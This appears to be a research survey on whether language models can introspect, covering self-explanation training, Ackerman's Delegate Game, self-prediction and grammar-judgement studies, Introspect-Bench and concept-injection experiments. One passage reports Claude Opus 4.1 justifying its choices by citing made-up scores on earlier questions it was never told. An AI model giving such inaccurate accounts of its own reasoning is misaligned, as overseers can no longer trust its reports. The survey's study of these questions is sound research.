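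The location account doesn't settle whether this would happen. The model can accept a description in one word, just as it can choose a washing machine, so a preference near the top of the stack might influence the answer. But the model would also have to compare the preference with the description, and the layers that do this may also come too early to use it. Running the test at step 1,000 and again at step 3,000 would show whether recognition improves before production or along with it.

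### Learning to explain oneself from fewer examples

Training on explanations is a more direct remedy, and it may take fewer examples when a model explains itself rather than another model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds strongly to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed each feature into the model they were training as if it were a word, and the model had to describe what the feature represented.

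Another language model judged Llama's final score to be 76 out of 100 and Qwen's to be 70. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score (about 54) and Qwen reached 35% (about 25). Llama also did better on the three other measures.

A likely reason, given by Li (2024) in *Introspective Interpretability*, is that a model explaining itself can use its existing internal code, while another model must first learn to translate that code. The results support this. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 when it had to learn the translation from scratch, but 74 when the researchers trained a translation beforehand. Llama 3 8B, whose internal activity is almost the same as that of its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B scored on its own features. Having a compatible code therefore seems to matter more than being the same model.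 Singh and colleagues accordingly regard the advantage as a consequence of how the models are built, not as evidence of introspection.

That explanation works less well for the questions about hints, where the explaining model sees only text and has no activity from another model to translate. After training, Qwen predicted exactly how removing a hint would affect its own answers 83% of the time, while Llama did so for Qwen's answers 58% of the time. For Llama's answers, Llama was right 64% of the time and Qwen 57%. Each model was better than the other at predicting itself, although it might have done so by working out its answer with and without the hint.

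In these experiments, the explaining model was a trained copy, and the original model it described did not change. If a developer trains a model to explain itself and then deploys that same model, its behaviour may no longer match the explanations, as Li warns. The reduction in examples was also found for descriptions of internal features, not behavioural tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues needed only 50 accurate reports to improve GPT-4o's answers about its weights, but they didn't train a second model to report those weights, so it's unclear whether one would have needed more reports.

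## Knowing whether one knows, with and without the answer in view

A model that says it is sure of an answer may only be repeating what people tend to say about questions of that kind. It gives better evidence of self-knowledge if it uses the information to get something done. Psychologists who study animals have the same problem, since an animal can't describe its doubts, and some of them let it skip a trial when it is unsure. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for language models. (Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states.)

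### Answer it or pass it on

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model plays with a simulated teammate. It first sees 50 questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so it can estimate how good the teammate is. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman also gives the model the same questions outside the game to find out which ones it can answer.

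Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right by itself, and the teammate gets half of any set right. The table shows five ways the model could play, assuming it gives the same answers as before.

| Way of playing | Model's own answers right | Teammate's answers right | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 of 100 | – | 40 |
| Passes on 50 at random | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45 |
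| Passes on everything | – | 50 of 100 | 50 |
| Passes on 50, mostly ones it would get wrong | 28 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 53 |
| Passes on exactly the 60 it would get wrong | 40 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 70 |

Passing at random helps the team because the teammate is better, but the model is still right on only 40% of the questions it answers itself. In the fourth row, it is right on 56%. Ackerman calls this 16-point rise the accuracy lift. A model that can't tell which questions it would get wrong should show no lift.

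The team total is a harder test, because leaving every question to the better player already scores quite well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that strategy, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Studying a model's choices also avoids some of the problems with relying on its explanations. When the instructions let Claude Opus 4.1 write more than its decision, it often justified the decision by citing its record on the first 50 questions. It claimed to have got 11 right in one explanation and 32 in another, though Ackerman had not told it its score.

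### Eight models with options, two without

An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives results for 11 models. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, eight models had an accuracy lift above chance. On SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers, only two did. People might show the opposite pattern, since they usually know at once whether they remember a fact but may have to work on a physics problem before they can tell whether they can solve it.

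GPQA and SimpleQA differ in both the kind of question and the format, so this result can't show which difference matters. Ackerman therefore made a version of GPQA without answer options and a version of SimpleQA with them, using Claude Opus 4 to write the false answers. If models were bad at judging their memory for facts, they should have kept their lift on the science questions without options and still failed on the factual questions with them. If they needed to see the answer, they should have lost their lift on the science questions and gained one on the factual questions.

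The results were closer to the second prediction. Several, but not all, of the models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once they had options. Without options, the models did much worse on the science questions.

That looks like a recognition advantage in judging one's own knowledge, but the accuracy lift also depends on how readily a model passes. If the model from the table passed on only 10 questions, all of which it would have got wrong, every pass would be a good decision. But it would then get 40 of its 90 answers right, or 44%, a lift of only 4 points. A model that passes on nearly everything leaves few answers from which to estimate its accuracy.

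Changed answers also affect the lift. Ackerman found that nearly 30% of the answers models gave in the game differed from their earlier ones. A new guess is much less likely to be right without answer options, so removing the options can lower a model's lift even if the model is just as good at deciding when to pass.

These two effects account for all six models that showed a lift on GPQA but not on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed too often. DeepSeek changed too many right answers to wrong ones, and Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same and also passed too often.

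Ackerman then used a measure that depends less on these effects, the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly outside the game. A score of 1 means the model answers only the questions it had got right, and all of them. The model in the fourth row of the table scores 0.33. The model that passes on only 10 questions scores 0.27, although its lift is a quarter as large. On this measure, results were much more similar across the four sets of questions, and most models did better than chance on each set. The highest score was 0.32.

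Ackerman's 2026 ICLR paper, which covers 17 models, keeps this more cautious conclusion. It controls for signs that a question is difficult, and its strongest correlations are between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the measure. Scores vary between question sets but don't differ significantly between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. So the contrast between eight models and two is poor evidence that models need to see the answer before they can judge whether they know it. More recent models did better, and the newest ones tested date from 2025, so current models may well score higher.

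### What the options give away

Seeing the answer options could still help a model judge what it knows. A model that can't recall a name may recognise it in a list, and could infer from that familiarity that it knows the answer. The options would then give it access to knowledge it couldn't otherwise consult. Alternatively, the options could help it judge how hard the question is, which another model could do equally well.

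*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also added options to SimpleQA, and these can reveal a lot about the answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Golden Gate isn't a person, and Pauling died in 1994. A model with no information about the award can therefore narrow the choice to two, which justifies higher confidence than it had without the list.

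Familiarity can also mislead a model. Pauling is the most famous name on the list, so a model that mistook familiarity for knowledge might answer confidently and be wrong. Singh and colleagues make the same point using research on people, whose apparent insight into their own memory can come from how familiar something seems. They argue that a model must not be able to pass a test of introspection by using cues in the question.

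The number of options also affects confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) measured models' confidence by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. Adding wrong answers made confidence fall faster than accuracy, which brought the two closer together in models with fewer than a billion parameters. If larger models react similarly, a list of options could change how often they pass a question on, even if they learn nothing from it about their own knowledge.

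Ackerman controlled for some of these possibilities, using each question's subject and type and the models' own estimates of how many college-educated people would get it right. The models clearly used such cues, sometimes to their disadvantage. Several were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had answered those more accurately than average. Even with these controls, whether a model had answered a question correctly helped to predict whether it would pass.

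An earlier round came closer to testing privileged access. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the record of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first 50 answers and predicted which of the later factual questions Sonnet would get right. Gemini's predictions helped to predict Sonnet's choices, so Sonnet was probably using information that an outsider could also see. But Sonnet's own earlier results improved the prediction further. This suggests that Sonnet had some information that Gemini lacked, though a single observer can't settle the matter, because one that was simply bad at predicting would leave the same gap.

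There is also a mechanical explanation that needs no self-knowledge. In the multiple-choice game, a model answers A, B, C or D, or passes to its teammate with T. Suppose T always has a probability of 30%. If the model favours A, that letter might have 60%, so the model answers. If it favours none of the four letters, each has 17.5%, so T is the most likely reply and the model passes. It makes the right decision in both cases without assessing its confidence.

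To test this, Ackerman had some of the models that had done well first reply only with whether they would answer, and showed them the question again if they chose to. Most still did better than chance, but by a smaller margin than before. The competition between letters may therefore explain part of the result, though probably not all of it.

The models may still have used signs of difficulty that Ackerman didn't measure, including signs in the options themselves. Their developers may also have trained them to recognise the kinds of question they are bad at, in which case they would be applying a learned rule about themselves rather than using their confidence in a particular answer. To test whether the options reveal how hard a question is, a researcher could show each question to other models, with and without options, and have them predict whether the first model will get it right. If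 the options improve these predictions as much as they improve the first model's own decisions, the options probably just reveal the question's difficulty.

### Which name do you know better?

A model can also choose between options based on what is generally well known. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how widely language models recognise people, software and other named things by asking 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 names. A model counted as recognising a name if its answer included a specific, correct fact that it couldn't have guessed from the question. The share of models that recognised a name serves as a measure of its fame.

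They then showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3,350 pairs of names and asked which name in each pair the model knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. From these choices, Li and Shi ranked the names for each model with a method that gives every name a strength. The larger the gap in strength between two names, the more likely the method expects the model to pick the stronger one.

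The rankings correlated with fame at between 0.53 and 0.61. Li and Shi also compared the rankings with how fully and accurately each model's earlier answer about a name matched a reference text. Among the names that a model knew, those correlations were between −0.09 and 0.04. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected how well known a name is, not how much the models knew about it.

The contrast between 0.6 and 0 is exaggerated, because the first figure includes names that a model didn't know and the second leaves them out, which removes the easiest comparisons. The record is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. A model may know hundreds of facts about a famous scientist and still miss most of those in the reference text, while a brief answer about an obscure programmer may cover everything in a short reference text. Li and Shi themselves say that these scores can't be used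 to compare depth of knowledge between names.

They also point out that the three models' rankings agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.90. A shared impression of fame would explain this, but so would accurate rankings, since the models presumably learned from much the same text and know many of the same things.

The models were better at telling names they knew from names they didn't. Given one of each, they picked the known name 63% to 74% of the time and the unknown name 9% to 14% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly declined to choose. When a known name was paired with an invented one, they preferred the invented name or rated the two equal in only 1 of 684 pairs.

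Fame could also explain much of that result, except in pairs where the model knew the less famous name and not the more famous one. In those pairs, the models picked the more famous name as the one they knew better in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 picked the name it knew 65% of the time, and the other two models did so 36% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the models declined to choose. These figures come from only 14 to 69 pairs per model, but they suggest that the models had some information about whether they knew a name at all. The experiment does not show that they could tell which of two known names they knew better. Asking them which name AI models in general know more about would be a useful control.

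Choosing between two options does not by itself give a model self-knowledge. In Li and Shi's test, the choice is still a statement the model makes about itself, and a plausible one is enough, whereas in the Delegate Game, a model that goes by how hard questions are in general delegates some it could have answered.

When Ackerman asked the models to rate their confidence directly, their ratings mostly followed signs of difficulty more closely than their choices in the game did, and followed their actual uncertainty less closely. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) found no significant evidence in any subject that models could express knowledge about themselves as individuals. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before stating their confidence.

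### Knowing facts and knowing habits

All of these tests concern what a model knows, not how it tends to behave. A model that declines questions it can't answer may still not know that it withdraws correct answers when users object.

The two kinds of self-knowledge probably also draw on different information. When a model reads a question about chemistry, it starts to work out an answer, and signs of uncertainty can arise in that computation. The question "Do you give way when users object?" contains no objection to respond to, so the model has no comparable signal unless it imagines an objection or has stored something about its own habits. Success in the Delegate Game is therefore weak evidence that a model can report its behavioural tendencies.

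The ways these tests can mislead carry over better to self-descriptions. A model choosing among self-descriptions could rely on what people commonly say about chatbots, much as it could pick the more famous of two names. Changing the format could also change how readily it accepts a description, just as the format seems to have affected how readily Ackerman's models passed questions on.

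## Grammar judgements and self-prediction

Two groups of researchers have tested whether language models have privileged access to their own behaviour and reached opposite conclusions. One group had models predict their own answers. The other compared models' judgements about English sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their responses to prompts they had not yet answered. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of its response if it had to continue the text "Near the summits of Mount". If it writes "Fuji" when given that text in a separate conversation, the right answer is "u". Models also had to predict whether their next number in a sequence would be even or odd, or whether they would choose the option that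 brought in more money. They had to answer without written reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common reply to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned them on roughly 30,000 of these questions with the right answers, and tested them on new kinds of prompt. For example, a model trained to predict how it would continue lists of countries was tested on lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

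That rise could have come from patterns in the training examples, which another model could learn too. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain why each did better at predicting itself. More data didn't help GPT-4o much, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

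The fine-tuned models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should give "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter. On lists of animals, Llama's average error in predicting its own probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, whereas GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was still 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Llama's advantage was clear when it had to supply a letter or a word, but not when it answered yes or no about which option it would choose. We would expect the reverse if models were better at recognising descriptions of their behaviour than at producing them, but the yes/no questions were also about different behaviour, which may explain the result.

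Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. Its answers to other prompts also changed, and on those prompts its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, it should have kept predicting the old answers. The test shows that the model's predictions change with its behaviour. It doesn't show that other models couldn't have made the same predictions, because no second model tried to predict the new behaviour.

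The researchers suspect that the model simulates its answer, with early layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be favourable. A model can hardly compose a whole review internally before it writes the first word. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", a behaviour close to giving way to objections.

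### Two measures of grammatical knowledge

The other group studied a speaker's knowledge of her language, the subject Dummett had in mind. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the researchers could measure its preference without asking it anything. If S₁ is the grammatical sentence and S₂ the ungrammatical one, the preference is

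D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

With natural logarithms, D = 3 means the model assigns the grammatical sentence about 20 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. D describes the model's behaviour directly, because the model generates text according to these probabilities.

The second measure, M, comes from a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", which the model answers with 1 or 2. M is the log probability of the number for the grammatical sentence minus that of the other number. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the sentences, and averaged the results to cancel out any bias towards one number. For example, if a model favours the grammatical sentence by 2 and the answer "1" by 0.5, the two orders give 2.5 and 1.5, which average to 2.

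Every model did better than chance on both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly on individual pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song and colleagues' test for privileged access works as follows:

1. Correlate model A's answers (M) with A's own probabilities (D) across all the sentence pairs.
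2. Correlate the same answers with the probabilities of every other model B.
3. Measure how alike A and B are by correlating their probabilities with each other.
4. Check whether A's answers fit A's own probabilities better than this likeness would lead one to expect.

The last two steps are needed because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers might fit its own probabilities best even if it had no access to them. The most informative comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as a version of the open model OLMo trained on the same data in a different order.

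The table gives invented numbers for two such models. Each number is the strength of the preference for the first of the two words shown.

| Sentence pair | A's probabilities | B's probabilities | A's answers without access | A's answers with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are/is here | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| These/This books are new | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody/Somebody has ever complained | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
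| Mary hurt herself/himself | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The children sleep/sleeps | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Correct choices** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Correlation with A's probabilities** | – | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| **Correlation with B's probabilities** | 0.90 | – | 0.61 | 0.90 |

All the numbers are positive, so A chooses the grammatical sentence every time, with or without access. Without access, its answers fit B's probabilities exactly as well as they fit its own. Those answers could come from what both models have learned about English, for instance from grammar books. With access, A's answers follow its own probabilities even in the third and fifth pairs, where the two models differ.

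The real results resembled the "without access" column. The main analysis used the 294 pairs, out of 1,048, on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. No model's answers correlated above 0.25 with its own probabilities. Among the OLMo models, a model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.13 with its own probabilities and 0.14 with those of the others. Across all 1,048 pairs, both figures were 0.36.

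Grammar judgements might hide privileged access because all good models agree on them, so a second experiment asked the models to choose which of two words better continued a text. Some texts came from Wikipedia or recent news. Others were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no right answer, so the models couldn't agree on them simply by all being correct. Again, the models showed no special advantage in matching their own probabilities.

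These results rule out strong access more convincingly than weak access. Suppose a model's answers correlated at 0.145 with its own probabilities because it consulted them, and a near twin's probabilities correlated at 0.9 with the model's. The answers would then correlate at about 0.13 with the twin's probabilities (0.145 × 0.9), and the difference between 0.145 and 0.13 would be easy to miss.

### Why the two studies disagree

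Song and colleagues argue that Binder's group did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently, so each might predict itself better simply because it resembles itself more than the other model does. Binder's group gave the predicting model thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour, and adding more eventually stopped helping. But examples of Llama's answers don't give GPT-4o the associations that lead Llama to write "Fuji".

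Comparison with a near twin is a demanding test of self-knowledge, though. If the twin predicts a model as well as the model predicts itself, the model may still have information about its own behaviour, even though that information isn't exclusive to it. A woman might predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant by asking herself what she would like, but her success wouldn't show that her sister doesn't know her own preferences. A model's self-predictions could also still be useful to someone who has only that model.

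*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a reading that fits both results, in which models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but don't need any awareness of their own processing to do so. Singh and colleagues also accept that a model that simulates its own answer has privileged access, but they don't count this as introspection in the strong sense. A model also uses its internal states to judge whether a review is favourable, but that isn't evidence that it examines them.

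Before fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly. Only GPT-4o did better than always giving the most common reply, and only slightly. The studies disagree mainly about whether fine-tuning teaches a model to use information it already had or gives it a new skill that works best on models like itself.

Other fine-tuning experiments have had mixed results. The models that learned to predict the effect of hints were more accurate about themselves than about each other. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were correct, with or without fine-tuning. One comparison was between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, so the training method should have suited both about equally. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving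 LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to make three families of open models better at answering questions about their own behaviour. They conclude that the gains don't consistently depend on privileged access. Training can therefore make self-reports more accurate even if the reports contain no information that outsiders lack.

The choice of task also matters. Binder and colleagues asked models what they themselves would write. In Song and colleagues' grammar experiment, only three of the eight wordings asked which sentence the model would produce. The other five asked about English, for example whether a sentence was acceptable, and a model can answer such questions correctly without using its own probabilities. The main results average over all eight wordings, so they could understate what models can do when asked about themselves. The word-prediction experiment included "Which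 word are you more likely to produce?", which is close to Binder and colleagues' questions, but its results are also averages.

Neither group combined the two designs. A researcher could fine-tune two near-identical OLMo models to predict the behaviour of one of them. If that model still predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, similarity would no longer be a convincing explanation.

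### Reading a thermometer

The groups also differ on what makes an accurate report introspective. Comșa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes help to cause it. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

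Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody used on her while she slept, and announces that she has a fever. She is right, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They repeated the experiment with four newer models, which nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same sentence.

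Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access in larger fine-tuned models, but their definition, read strictly, seems to exclude those results. An outsider can give Llama the text about Mount Fuji and read the second letter of its reply, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict that letter. Binder and colleagues admit that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

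### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, claim to have found privileged access in leading models without any fine-tuning. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the third.
- It predicts how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
- It reads a text it wrote and picks the prompt that led to it from several paraphrases.
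- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

On average, models scored higher on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The eleven models included Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, and older or smaller models such as GPT-4o mini.

Naphade and colleagues tried to choose tasks with no standard answer, so that a model couldn't predict itself by predicting what any model would do. To check this, they scored how similar in meaning eleven models' responses were, with 1 meaning identical. The average score for the two most similar responses ranged from 0.77 for the clues to 0.94 for the dilemmas. The dilemma score suggests considerable agreement, although it covers only the closest pair.

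Another control tests whether a model predicts its considered decision by simply giving its immediate one. The researchers asked for both a prediction and an immediate answer, and GPT-5.2's prediction was closer to its eventual decision. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If so, the prediction may be more accurate because the model thinks more carefully about the dilemma, not because it has information about itself.

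Introspect-Bench has no near-identical models for comparison, so Song and colleagues' objection applies to it as well. In the clue game, for example, a model may guess its own clues more easily because they reflect its own associations, but a near-identical model would share most of those associations. The game also leaves little room for differences, since every model scored above 90%.

The scores are hard to interpret. A result labelled "Self Introspection" averages 64.2% over the four tasks, lower than five of the ten named models, and Naphade and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The self score is 39% on the task closest to recognition, which is picking out a prompt. They describe this task as having five candidates, but the prompt they reproduce lists three. Corrected for guessing, the score is 0.24 with five candidates and 0.09 with three. Their reference for the study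 they call their closest precedent also has a placeholder instead of an identifying number. The benchmark is therefore weak support for privileged access until others repeat it with closer comparisons.

### Knowing English or knowing oneself

A model that accepts "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and rejects the version with "is" shows some knowledge of English. In Dummett's terms, this is knowledge shown in practice, since nobody has offered the model a statement of the rule. A model that had learned the rule from a grammar book but often broke it in its own writing could give the same answers. Even when asked "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?", a model can answer without using any information about its own behaviour, by guessing that a competent writer will produce the grammatical sentence.

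The same difficulty arises when a model could pick the accurate self-description from general knowledge. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model so that one withdraws 70% of its correct answers when users object and the other withdraws 20%. Both copies were trained on the same complaints about chatbots. A questioner shows each copy both descriptions and asks which one fits. If both choose the 70% description, only the first copy is right, though both may have answered for the same reason. If each copy reliably chooses its own description, their shared knowledge of chatbots can't explain the difference.

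## Injected concepts: noticing a change and naming it

Researchers usually can't check a model's reports about its internal state, because they don't know what that state is. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a known pattern to the state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced it as a test of introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

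To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activity at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a list of numbers, v, representing what was peculiar to bread. In a new conversation, he added this list to the model's activity at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activity the model would otherwise have had and α is the strength of the injection. Adding a steering vector for risk works the same way.

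Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 concepts when the injection used the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

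The rule about order excludes replies in which the model identifies the concept by reading its own output. After one injection, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, began to describe its mental state, and wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence. Only then did it say that amphitheaters must be the injected thought, which any reader could have inferred from the reply.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must be internal, which rules out the amphitheaters reply. The model must also register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and not merely turn the state into words.

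His example for the last criterion is a model that researchers steer towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with an ordinary opening, "I am thinking about", and the steering makes it continue with "love". The answer is correct, but the model did not recognise its state before it produced the word.

The yes/no question is meant to avoid this problem. A pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to "yes". The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

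### More detections than correct names

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives each model's rate at its best layer, excluding incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections reported | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Injected concept named correctly | 13.9% | 12.9% |
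| False alarms with nothing injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Qwen's two figures come from different layers, so they don't show that it named a quarter of the injections it noticed at either layer. The paper also gives a lower peak of 36.6% for what seems to be the same condition in its second experiment, so 53.9% is best treated as approximate. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because they come from few trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 trials.

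Trials without an injection also can't show whether the injection itself makes a model more likely to agree. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen questions with the correct answer "no" during injections. Qwen still answered "no" to most plain ones, such as whether most spiders have six legs. But at one of the settings where it detected injections well, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time when they told it they could give it the sensation of having hands, and it agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but some of those reports were probably just agreement.

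At many layers, Qwen was also about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took the difference between the two rates at other layers as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. However, the question about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it reported few injections at the early layers, and they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

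### Where the correct names come from

Injecting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread whatever the question is. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this side effect produces the correct names. On their account, the model detects that something is wrong but can't identify what. When it then has to name something, a strong enough injection makes it output "bread".

When the injection isn't strong enough, the model usually names "apple". Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald reason that a model with some access to the content would at least make related guesses. Their scoring weakens this argument because they told the grader to accept related words, such as "weather" for lightning, so few near misses would have been marked wrong. Still, a model with good access to the content would be unlikely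 to say "apple" so often.

The timing of the answers is better evidence. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. If the model had identified the concept when it noticed the injection, the correct names shouldn't have taken longer than the wrong ones. A continuing push towards the word would explain the delay, because a longer reply gives the word more chances to appear.

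The researchers also stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but when the injection was at layer 50 or later, it mentioned the right concept much less often, which fits the side-effect account for late injections. For injections at layers 20 to 40, where Qwen's reports of injections are most credible, stopping early made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. The injected pattern might have left enough of a trace to keep making the word more likely, or Qwen might have had some access to the content.

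In another test, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept itself, for example "Bread." Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and reported an injection up to 11.4 points more often. Naming a concept and noticing an injection can therefore change by different amounts, although a visible clue to the name was likely to help naming more.

### A default "no" that an injection switches off

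*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by a group that includes Lindsey, looked for what makes Gemma 3 27B answer "yes" when a concept is injected. The researchers found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and together these suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

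Resetting the 200 strongest gate features to their usual levels during an injection reduced the share of injections that Gemma reported from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. So Gemma can often name a concept when it would otherwise have denied noticing anything, and Qwen can notice an injection without being able to name the concept.

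Some of the early features are related to the injected concept, as when injecting "granite" activates features for geological terms. Others respond to exclamations and changes of subject in informal writing. Both kinds act on the same set of gates, so the model can give the same "yes" whether the concept was granite or bread.

Training also affects how readily a model says "yes". When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, it reported 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. These injections were weaker than those in the gate experiments. Gemma had apparently been able to detect many injections that it wasn't prepared to report, and Dummett's definition requires a speaker to be both able and prepared.

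### Odd prompts set off the same alarm

In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they put odd text in the prompt without altering the model's activity. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and had to bring sushi into every response.

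When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that there was or was not an injected thought, it reported one in 10.9% of trials with real injections, 48.5% of trials with odd text, and none of the ordinary trials. "Injected thought" may have been the closest available answer for odd text about sushi, so the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows the percentage of trials in which Llama 3.1 70B gave each answer under one of the researchers' two wordings.

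| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
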